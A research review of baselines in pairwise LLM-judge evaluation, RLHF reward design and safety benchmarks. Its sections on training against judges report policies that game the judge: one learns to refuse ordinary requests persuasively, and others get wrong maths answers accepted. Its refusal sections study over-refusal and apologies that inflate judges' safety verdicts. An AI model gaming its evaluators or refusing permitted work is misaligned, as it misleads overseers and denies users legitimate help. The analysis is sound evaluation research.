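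Most of these changes have little to do with cycles. Each inconsistent pair needs at least one verdict changed, because its two verdicts can't both fit the same ranking. On the hard version, 25.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15 pairs were inconsistent, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, inconsistent pairs account for 6.54 of 6.70. This is consistent with Brocai and Becker, who found almost no true cycles. People look worse because inconsistent pairs account for a smaller share of their changes, 4.98 of 6.52, but a different person judged each order, so their figures include disagreements between people.

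When Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair, the inconsistency fell by 16%. This supports the idea that judges change their criteria from pair to pair.

### Choosing a baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a single baseline only when there is no better design:

- If the experiment has a natural point of comparison, use that as the baseline and draw no conclusions about the other pairs. In a test of a new training method against a similar existing one, for example, the newly trained model should be the baseline.
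- With two or three models, compare every pair. Three models need three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline.
- With four or more models, consider whether the question really needs a full ranking. Someone testing a new method, a cheaper version and an improved version may need only a few specific comparisons.
- If it does need a full ranking, use existing leaderboards to avoid the strongest and weakest models, check the baseline's informativeness on a small sample, and report it with the results.

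The sample can be as small as ten prompts. At that size, the estimated informativeness of the 22 possible baselines had a correlation above 0.86 with the full figures, and the strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative. Comparing all 22 models on ten prompts takes 2,310 comparisons, far fewer than one full run with a single baseline. This check would also have revealed the Language Model Council's problem with GPT-4-0613, which someone looking at Chatbot Arena would have missed.

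A baseline can become unsuitable as models improve, because "mid-strength" is relative to the models being compared. Gemma 3 27B worked well for a group of models from 2024 and 2025. If 90% of a newer group beat it on a typical prompt, its informativeness would be about 18% on a win-or-lose scale, and the evaluator would need a stronger baseline. Scores against the new baseline can't be compared with older scores, as happened on AlpacaEval, unless the evaluator runs the old models again.

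The experiment used no commercial judges, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect similar results from them. It also included no random baseline. Even Llama 4 Maverick and Falcon 40B are working chatbots that answer the question, so the 2% figure for a near-random opponent was calculated from the formula, not measured. A judge that gives graded verdicts might get somewhat more information from such an opponent by separating narrow wins from clear ones, but nearly every competent answer should clearly beat random text.

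## Language models trained to win a judge's comparisons

A poor baseline on a leaderboard makes models hard to rank. In reinforcement learning, the comparison supplies the reward, so a poor baseline also affects what the model learns. The policy usually generates a group of outputs for each prompt, and the judge rewards each one.

That reward can use a baseline as a fixed opponent. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), for example, the judge compares each new output with a stored reference answer. Developers can also have a reward model score a stored output and subtract that score from the new output's. Or they can drop the stored text and reward each output for its win rate against the policy's other outputs for the same prompt.

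### When the policy outgrows its opponent

Suppose the policy writes eight outputs for a prompt, four ordinary and four that score 1 point higher on the Bradley-Terry scale. The table shows the verdicts against a fixed opponent as the ordinary outputs' lead over it grows.

| Lead of the ordinary outputs | Ordinary outputs' win rate | Better outputs' win rate | Difference (points) | Groups with eight identical verdicts |
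|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 50% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 91% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.91% | 0.16 | 99% |

At a lead of 6, all eight outputs win in 99% of groups. The rewards in those groups are identical, so training doesn't favour the better outputs, even though the outputs differ in quality as much as they do at smaller leads.

If the eight outputs compete with one another instead, a better one wins 63.2% of its comparisons on average and an ordinary one 36.8%, at every stage of training. The group's average is always 50%, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The whole policy could improve or decline by 6 points and the rewards would look the same, so a developer has to measure progress another way.

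Subtracting a stored score avoids both problems. The better outputs keep their 1-point advantage, and the ordinary outputs' reward rises from 0 to 6, which reflects the progress. However, the reward model has to be accurate for outputs that score far above the baseline, and a larger lead always increases the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the reward through a logistic function to restore some saturation.

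### Subtracting a stored baseline

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five outputs per prompt from the model they were about to train, and stored the reward model's scores for them. The reward for a new output $y$ was then

$$r(x,y)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r\big(x,y_j^{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of stored outputs. The subtraction removes the Bradley-Terry model's arbitrary constant for each prompt. It doesn't change which of two outputs to the same prompt scores higher, or which policy is best under the usual objective. Any benefit must come from how the training runs, and Shen and colleagues do list lower variance among their reasons.

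They also multiplied the reduced reward to restore its original average. This can magnify the differences in reward between outputs, which has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty and might explain part of the gain.

The method did better than ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm). GPT-4 compared the outputs, and people settled the cases it left undecided. On harmlessness prompts, the new method won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 58% and lost 35% in one table, but won 48% and lost 29.5% in another, for what appears to be the same comparison. Its net lead on helpfulness grew with the number of stored outputs, from 2.9 points with one to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five.

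The size of the measured improvement depended on which outside reward model was the judge. On general dialogue, UltraRM rated the new method above PPO 54.4% of the time and PairRM did so 77.2% of the time, even though both reward models were trained on the same preference dataset.

The stored outputs come from the starting model, so they fall behind as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues suggest replacing them with outputs from the trained policy before a second round. Other methods recompute the baseline at every step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting a stored score as well has no effect, because it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels that shift.

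### An opponent from the same group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write, mostly in Chinese. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's outputs at random and had a judge compare the others with it. Each of the others earned +1 if it won and −1 otherwise. With 16 outputs, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the same choice between comparing all pairs and using a single "pivot" output.

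Jia and colleagues considered using the best output from an earlier step as the opponent, but it soon became too weak. A random opponent can also be unusually good or bad, and then nearly all the verdicts agree. The researchers therefore discarded any group of 16 whose verdicts split more unevenly than 12 to 4.

Training with the temporary opponent raised the model's score on the paper's own writing test from 1.23 to 3.84. GRPO with an ordinary reward model raised it only to 2.83, even though that reward model was the more accurate judge of creative writing on fixed pairs (64.7% to 57.5%). The policy trained with the reward model drifted into largely unreadable text, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, while the policy trained with the temporary opponent scored 8.29.

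Human raters found a smaller difference when both methods started from a model already fine-tuned for writing. They preferred the temporary-opponent version on 28 prompts and the other on 18, with 120 ties, and a difference that small could be chance. The two methods also used different judges, so the experiment can't show how much the temporary opponent contributed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, kept the judge the same and changed only the opponents. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan trips, having it write eight plans at a time, then measured its win rate against stored plans from leading commercial models.

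| Opponents during training | Comparisons per group | Win rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| One plan from the same policy | 7 | 27.8% |
| One plan to seed the others, then a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every other plan in the group | 28 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing each plan with a single opponent shows how far the plan beats that opponent but misses small differences between the other plans. Their results support this less clearly than the averages suggest, because the whole advantage over using a single opponent comes from one of the five kinds of task, searching for nearby places. On the other four, training with a single opponent averaged 24.4%, the knockout 23.2% and the full set of comparisons 24.5%.

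Training can add back some absolute standards. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the randomly chosen opponent and added a bonus or penalty for each requirement that software can check, such as a word limit. If training doesn't subtract the group's mean from these rewards, it penalizes a group in which every output breaks the limit, which comparisons alone can't do. The trained model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, but about 70% of that gain came from one benchmark.

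### Training against copies of a gold-standard judge

Whichever opponent a developer chooses, the judge still decides who wins. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when a policy trains against a judge for a long time. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the "gold-standard" judge, meaning that its verdicts counted as correct. It scored outputs from 0 to 9, and its scores became the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

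Some of the small judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then mainly taught them to keep to the required format.

The researchers used the small judges to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies. Each policy trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and wrote eight outputs per prompt, so the baseline in the reward was the mean score of those eight outputs. The gold judge then scored the policies' outputs for 1,000 new prompts.

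With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

For the policies trained with the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges, scores from the gold judge also kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The training had succeeded by the usual standard, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the Llama policy trained with the four-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests and present the refusals as correct.

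On Arena-Hard-v2.0, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the same Llama policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, after the benchmark's correction for style. Against the same baseline, Gemini 2.5 won 85.2% and o3 won 92.4%. On the hard prompts, where the baseline was o3-mini, the Llama policy won 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

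### What made the difference between the judges

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold judge, from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), and how the gold judge's scores for the policies changed.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Collapsed |
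| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, imitating short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Higher, but varied by policy |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against it collapsed. Agreement on ordinary outputs therefore didn't predict how robust a judge would be to a policy trained to win its comparisons.

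A likely explanation is that the judges had different weaknesses. A judge that learns only the gold judge's scores will make mistakes of its own, and a policy that exploits them will score poorly with the gold judge. A judge that also learns the gold judge's reasoning is a better copy, but it may pick up the gold judge's mistakes, so a policy that exploits them can mislead both judges, making the failure harder to detect.

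Two other changes helped little. A KL penalty, tested at four strengths, never prevented the collapse with the 14B non-reasoning judge. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B reasoning judge that hadn't been trained on the gold judge's labels produced only small improvements.

### The pairwise version

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compare two outputs, again training them on the gold judge's labels. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B matched the gold judge's choice on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning version on 94.8%. The reward for the $i$-th of $G$ outputs was its win rate within the group,

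$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers output } i \text{ to output } j\big].$$

For a group of eight outputs, the judge has to compare 28 pairs instead of giving eight scores, and training took about six times as long. Only Llama-3.1-8B was trained this way.

The average reward is always one half before GRPO subtracts the mean, so it can't show whether the policy is improving or whether a trick that misleads the judge is spreading. The first output to use the trick may win all seven of its comparisons, but the average stays at one half, even once all eight outputs use it. To follow progress, the researchers compared the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

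Again, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge exploited that judge and did badly with the gold judge, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well with both. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the reasoning judge nearly matched o3 with the style correction and easily beat it without the correction.

| Model and scoring | Creative writing, against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Hard prompts, against o3-mini |
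|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, style-corrected | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| o3, style-corrected | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, raw | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| o3, raw | 89.3% | 80.8% |

This policy had also learned to produce text that misled the judge. The style correction lowered its scores, but only to the level of the best genuine model.

### Why a stronger baseline and a second judge missed it

A stronger baseline would have lowered the win rate without showing that anything was wrong. The first Llama policy won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3 won 92.4% against the same baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy would therefore win about 41% of comparisons with o3, which would look like an excellent result for a model with eight billion parameters. A stronger opponent's better essay may still lose if the judge treats refusal as the right response.

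The baseline for the hard prompts was a different model, o3-mini. The policy scored 39.1% against it, which placed the policy between two Claude models and gave no sign of a fault.

GPT-4.1 was already a second judge that the policy had never trained against. Arena-Hard also used different prompts from those in training, and it compared pairs of outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. A second judge can expose a trick only if the trick doesn't work on it, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share some weaknesses because both come from OpenAI. The gold judge's prompt already included an instruction to mark down outputs designed to win a high score. Adding rules against the pattern didn't help either, and the judge still missed it.

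Judges from different developers can share weaknesses too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on school maths problems, suppressing their ability to reason and using a judge that saw no reference answer. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers the training had produced, and using the panel as the reward didn't solve the problem.

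Liu and colleagues found the fault by reading more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs, which all followed the same strategy. A much smaller sample would have been enough. Even if only one output in ten had the fault, 30 random outputs would include at least one example 96% of the time.

When a task has known answers, checking outputs against them works as well as reading the outputs and takes less effort. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on the same kind of maths problem with eight judges, none of which saw the reference answer. In one case, a three-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 69% of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers to 90%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Rewarding the same policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so it had room to improve.

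Some of the accepted mistakes were obvious. One solution had the right steps but gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with seven billion parameters accepted it.

Wang found that larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 98% of the same policy's wrong answers, the three-billion one 78% and the seven-billion one 54%. Liu and colleagues saw a collapse with every size of non-reasoning judge, but they trained for up to 1,200 steps, while Wang measured these rates after 100 to 150, so Wang's results may be less encouraging than they seem.

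A judge's score can become misleading even if the policy doesn't change. Schweisthal and colleagues had models write many answers to each maths problem, then picked the one a reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the winner's score kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

Evaluators can count specific faults in creative writing even though it has no answer key. Very few ordinary writing requests call for a refusal, so the refusal rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts would probably have exposed the first Llama policy without anyone judging its prose. Testing the judge with a model that always gives the same plain refusal is useful in safety evaluation, but it might have missed this problem because a plain refusal lacks the text that made the policy's refusals persuasive.

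## Harmlessness comparisons and the model that always refuses

Safety evaluators often ask a pairwise judge which of two replies is less harmful. The baseline is usually an earlier or less safe model, such as the same model before its safety training. This baseline is useful for measuring how much the training helped, but the win rate may not show how much harm remains. A model that refuses every request can also get the top score.

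### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from a copy of Alpaca-7B that they had trained at Peking University. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful replies to the same prompts. Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of its replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful.

The training data came from crowdworkers, who labelled each reply safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. For example, a refusal to explain how to become a serial killer is less helpful than a full answer but also less harmful. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

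The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies. For a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model $C$ minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero point open. The other two terms fix it by pushing harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. In effect, they compare every reply with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe. The sign of the score then classifies a reply without an opponent.

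Reinforcement learning maximised the policy's average reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. The weight on cost rose whenever the policy exceeded the limit and fell when it was well below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, and the very high and very low ones improved one objective but worsened the other. Three rounds of training produced the models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful replies and added them to the training set.

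GPT-4 and human evaluators then compared the four models' replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo scores. Elo, the rating system used in chess, is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. The last column below gives Beaver-v3's win rate against Alpaca-7B, calculated from its lead in harmlessness.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness (Elo) | Gain in harmlessness (Elo) | Implied harmlessness win rate |
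|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 | 82% |
| People | 364 | 238 | 80% |

Crowdworkers marked 2.45% of Beaver-v3's replies as harmful, a roughly 22-fold reduction. A win rate of 80% doesn't show how large that reduction was.

Later researchers have reused both the starting model and the judges. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) starts from the same Alpaca-7B and uses the first-round reward and cost models for both training and evaluation. Gains measured by the same models used in training need a check from another source.

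### How the baseline's unsafe rate sets the score

Suppose every reply is either safe or unsafe, and the judge declares a tie when both replies are the same. Let $a$ be the tested model's unsafe rate, $b$ the baseline's, and $u$ the share of prompts on which both replies are unsafe. The tested model wins when only the baseline's reply is unsafe, which happens on $b-u$ of the prompts, and it loses on $a-u$. With ties counted as half, the win rate is

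$$W = 0.5+0.5\big[(b-u)-(a-u)\big] = 0.5+0.5(b-a).$$

Because $u$ cancels, the formula holds even if both models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Against a baseline that is unsafe 60% of the time, a model that is unsafe 10% of the time scores 75%, and one that is unsafe 1% of the time scores 79.5%. This tenfold drop in unsafe responses raises the score by 4.5 points, and another tenfold drop, to 0.1%, would add only 0.45 points.

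The table shows the effect of using safer baselines. The last column is the number of prompts needed to tell the two models apart at the 5% significance level with 80% power, as before, assuming the baseline and the tested models fail independently.

| Baseline's unsafe rate | Score of the model at 10% | Score of the model at 1% | Difference (points) | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
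| 60% | 75.0% | 79.5% | 4.5 | about 560 |
| 10% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 4.5 | about 270 |
| 1% | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5 | about 120 |

The difference is the same in every row, so a weak baseline doesn't narrow the gap between scores as it does under the Bradley-Terry model. It does add noise, because the tested model's wins depend on whether the baseline happened to fail. The best baseline here is therefore a very safe model, whereas a mid-strength model worked best on Arena-Hard. Simply counting each model's unsafe replies does slightly better, needing just under 100 prompts. If the judge can't declare ties and picks at random between equally safe replies, the comparison with the 60% baseline needs about 1,360 prompts.

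A win rate alone also doesn't show how unsafe the tested model is. A 75% win rate could come from unsafe rates of 10% for the model and 60% for the baseline, 0% and 50%, or 50% and 100%. Reporting the unsafe rates removes the ambiguity.

Real judges don't follow the formula exactly. It predicts a win rate of 75.3% for Beaver-v3 against Alpaca-7B, somewhat below the 80% and 82% implied by the Elo scores. One likely reason is that two unsafe replies, or two safe ones, need not tie. Some unsafe replies are worse than others, and GPT-4's harmlessness prompt included an instruction to favour more helpful information once a reply was safe. The Elo scores also come from a fit to all four models, so the win rates they imply can differ from the direct win rate.

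Labelling replies as safe or unsafe may be easier than ranking them. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of replies correctly but matched human rankings on only 70.4% of pairs.

### The highest possible score

A model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, so its score is $0.5+0.5b$, the highest the formula allows. It scores 80% against the baseline that is unsafe 60% of the time, and 76.5% against Alpaca-7B, slightly more than the 75.3% the formula gives Beaver-v3.

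A model that always refuses is the safety-testing equivalent of a constant-output model. A constant-output model's high score on AlpacaEval exposes a faulty judge, but here the judge may be working perfectly, since a plain refusal of a harmful request is harmless. The evaluator has asked the judge only about harmlessness, and a good assistant should also be helpful.

Telling the judge to prefer the more helpful of two safe replies partly fixes the problem, but how well it works depends on how often the baseline is unsafe. Let $b$ be the fraction of the baseline's replies that are unsafe. If the refusal loses every comparison in which the baseline's reply is safe, its score drops from $0.5+0.5b$ to $b$. The always-refusing model would still win 53% of comparisons against Alpaca-7B, but only 5% against a baseline that is unsafe 5% of the time.

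Developers are unlikely to release a model that refuses everything, but training can push a model in that direction. A fixed weight on harmlessness will cause this if it is too high, and some policies have learned to refuse ordinary requests because their judges rewarded refusals.

### Prompts to refuse and prompts to answer

A second set of prompts, made up of harmless requests that a model should answer, exposes one that always refuses. These prompts are most useful when they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, because a model that reacts to alarming words will refuse them.

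RM-Bench applies this idea to judges. Liu and colleagues divided its safety domain into 157 harmless prompts, where the judge should prefer the answer, and 284 harmful ones, where it should prefer the refusal. The table gives accuracy on the normal split, where both replies have the same style.

| Judge | Prompts to answer | Prompts to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the refusal | 0% | 100% |
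| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 38.2% | 99.1% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.6% | 95.7% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 94.3% | 29.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4% | 98.8% |

StableLM scores slightly better than Skywork on harmful prompts, but it usually prefers a refusal on harmless ones too. The two Tülu judges, which differ in their preference data, make opposite mistakes. This may be because HH-RLHF contains many comparisons about harmlessness, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena mostly vote for the answer they found more useful.

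An average over both sets can hide such a bias. Liu and colleagues' published safety averages weight the two sets equally, so a judge that always prefers the refusal would get 50%. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark's official scoring code pools the examples instead. The same judge would then get 64%, because there are more harmful prompts.

When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training pairs to reduce style bias, the drop in safety accuracy was almost entirely on harmless prompts. On the normal split, accuracy on these prompts fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, while accuracy on harmful prompts rose from 98.6% to 99.4%. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown a small improvement. Setting separate targets for harmless and harmful prompts, and for each of the other subjects, avoided the drop, but it made the gain on the hard split 4 points smaller and the loss on RewardBench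 2 about 3 points larger.

The same pairing works for the models being judged. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful ones. The table shows the results for five of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark of borderline prompts. The last column applies the formula above, with DeepSeek-R1-7B as the baseline.

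| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Unsafe on harmful prompts | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 50.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 64.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 64.8% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 64.9% |
| Always refuses | 100% | 0.00% | 64.9% |

On harmlessness alone, the last four are practically tied. Yet Llama refuses harmless prompts 14 times as often as Qwen, and the model that always refuses is useless. As Airavata's results show, frequent refusals also don't guarantee safety.

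Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two failures (−0.03) and concluded that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is too strong for 21 models, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Across 32 models, OR-Bench found that safer models refused more harmless prompts. Some trade-off may well exist on average, but Qwen shows that a model can do well on both.

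### Recent refusal rates

Newer models still differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in groups of three that set the same kind of task and change only the target: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and, for example, a toxin under special legal controls. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of three language models classified the replies. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

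The researchers measure how well a model discriminates with Youden's J, which is usually the refusal rate on prompts to refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts to answer. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always or never refuses scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was no better than its predecessors at detecting the riskiest prompts, and its J was 65% lower than theirs, presumably because it refused more of the other prompts.

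Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that some part of the company's service applies a few standard refusal templates, rather than the model reasoning about each case. If they are right, the service behaves much like a constant-output model on those prompts.

J depends on which prompts a model should refuse, which is debatable here. Weidener and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test on legitimate research prompts, but a model must refuse the riskiest of them to get a high J. They included 15 clearer prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those. Counting refusals also misses replies that hedge but still help, which they found in nine of 18 frontier models on the riskiest prompts.

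Refusal rates on ordinary requests are much lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) measured refusals on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some harmful prompts probably remain in the sample, so the ideal rate is above zero. Beam was less willing to answer harmless requests that touched on dangerous subjects, but these figures suggest that its caution doesn't extend to everyday requests. A safety evaluation needs both kinds of harmless prompt to show this difference.

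### An apology in front of the same reply

So far the judge has recognised harm correctly. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether judges respond to harm itself or to wording that usually accompanies safe replies. They collected 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Eleven language models from five families judged which reply in each pair was safer, with ties allowed.

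The researchers altered replies in ways that shouldn't affect their safety. In one version, they put a sentence of apology and refusal before the reply and left the rest unchanged, including the harmful content. In another, a language model made the reply wordier without changing its meaning. They also added fake sources or a closing offer of help, and swapped the order of the replies.

In one test, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of that reply, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the altered copy's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of all comparisons. In a more realistic test, the researchers altered all the replies from one of two competing models and measured the change in that model's win rate. For position, a positive number means the judge favoured whichever reply came first.

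| Judge | Apology, same reply | Wordiness, same reply | Apology, two models | Wordiness, two models | Position, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −25 | 15 | −1 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −14 | 13 | −1 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −12 | 10 | −1 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −5 | 4 | 0 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
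| Command R | −49 | 8 | −8 | −1 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy as safer. Wordiness had much less effect, and several judges penalized it. In the comparison between two models, wordiness changed no judge's win rate by more than about 2 points.

By the formula above, cutting the unsafe rate from 10% to 1% adds 4.5 points. Putting an apology before every reply added 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo, as much as a 30-point drop in the unsafe rate would.

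A less safe baseline makes this bias worse. Safety-trained models often apologise when they refuse, while a model without that training refuses less often, so most of the apologies come from the safety-trained model. The effect would partly cancel if the baseline also refused harmful requests. Running each pair in both orders does not remove this bias.

Agreement with human annotators did not identify the robust judges either. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often (71%) despite its strong preference for apologies, while Command R Plus, which barely reacted to them, had the joint lowest agreement (62%). Differences in instructions may have lowered agreement for every judge, because annotators were encouraged to choose the better-quality reply when both were equally safe, while the judges were told to declare a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work at Cohere, which makes the Command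 models.

They then combined judges by majority vote. The best of three panels was Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their accuracy or robustness and because Claude and Llama had opposite position biases. This panel was much less sensitive to the alterations than individual judges generally were, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, though apologies and position still affected its verdicts. A majority vote can cancel opposite biases, but nearly all of these judges favoured apologies.

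The judges in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, still lists style among the main problems. It warns that a model may format its refusals differently from its other replies, which could distort safety scores as an apology can.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest replacing the general question of which reply is safer with specific ones, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. The answers would give an unsafe rate for each model without a baseline, though the rate would still depend on the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B label the same replies. The two judges largely agreed on how often models refused harmless prompts but differed substantially on how often they complied with harmful ones.

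## Professionals' work as the baseline in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used a baseline that has a meaning outside the test: work delivered by an experienced professional.

### Tasks from people's own jobs

OpenAI researchers started with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, 44 in all. They then recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in those occupations, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten.

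Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results cover a public "gold" subset of 220, five for each occupation. Half of the gold tasks would take a professional five hours or more.

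The baseline is the professional's deliverable, which may have a small advantage because its author can know things about the job that the request leaves out. However, reviewers checked that someone else in the occupation could complete the task from the material provided.

### Blind comparison by experts

Other experts in the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked the deliverables without being told who or what had made them. Each model attempted every gold task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took at least about 2,000 hours of expert time.

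The graders could sometimes guess the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. The margin of error is between about 2 points, if all 1,980 verdicts are independent, and nearly 7, if the nine verdicts on each task always agree.

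### Wins and ties

GDPval's headline figure counts a tie as a full success, while a win rate counts it as half. Two models that both score 50% on the headline figure can therefore have quite different win rates.

| Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins and ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
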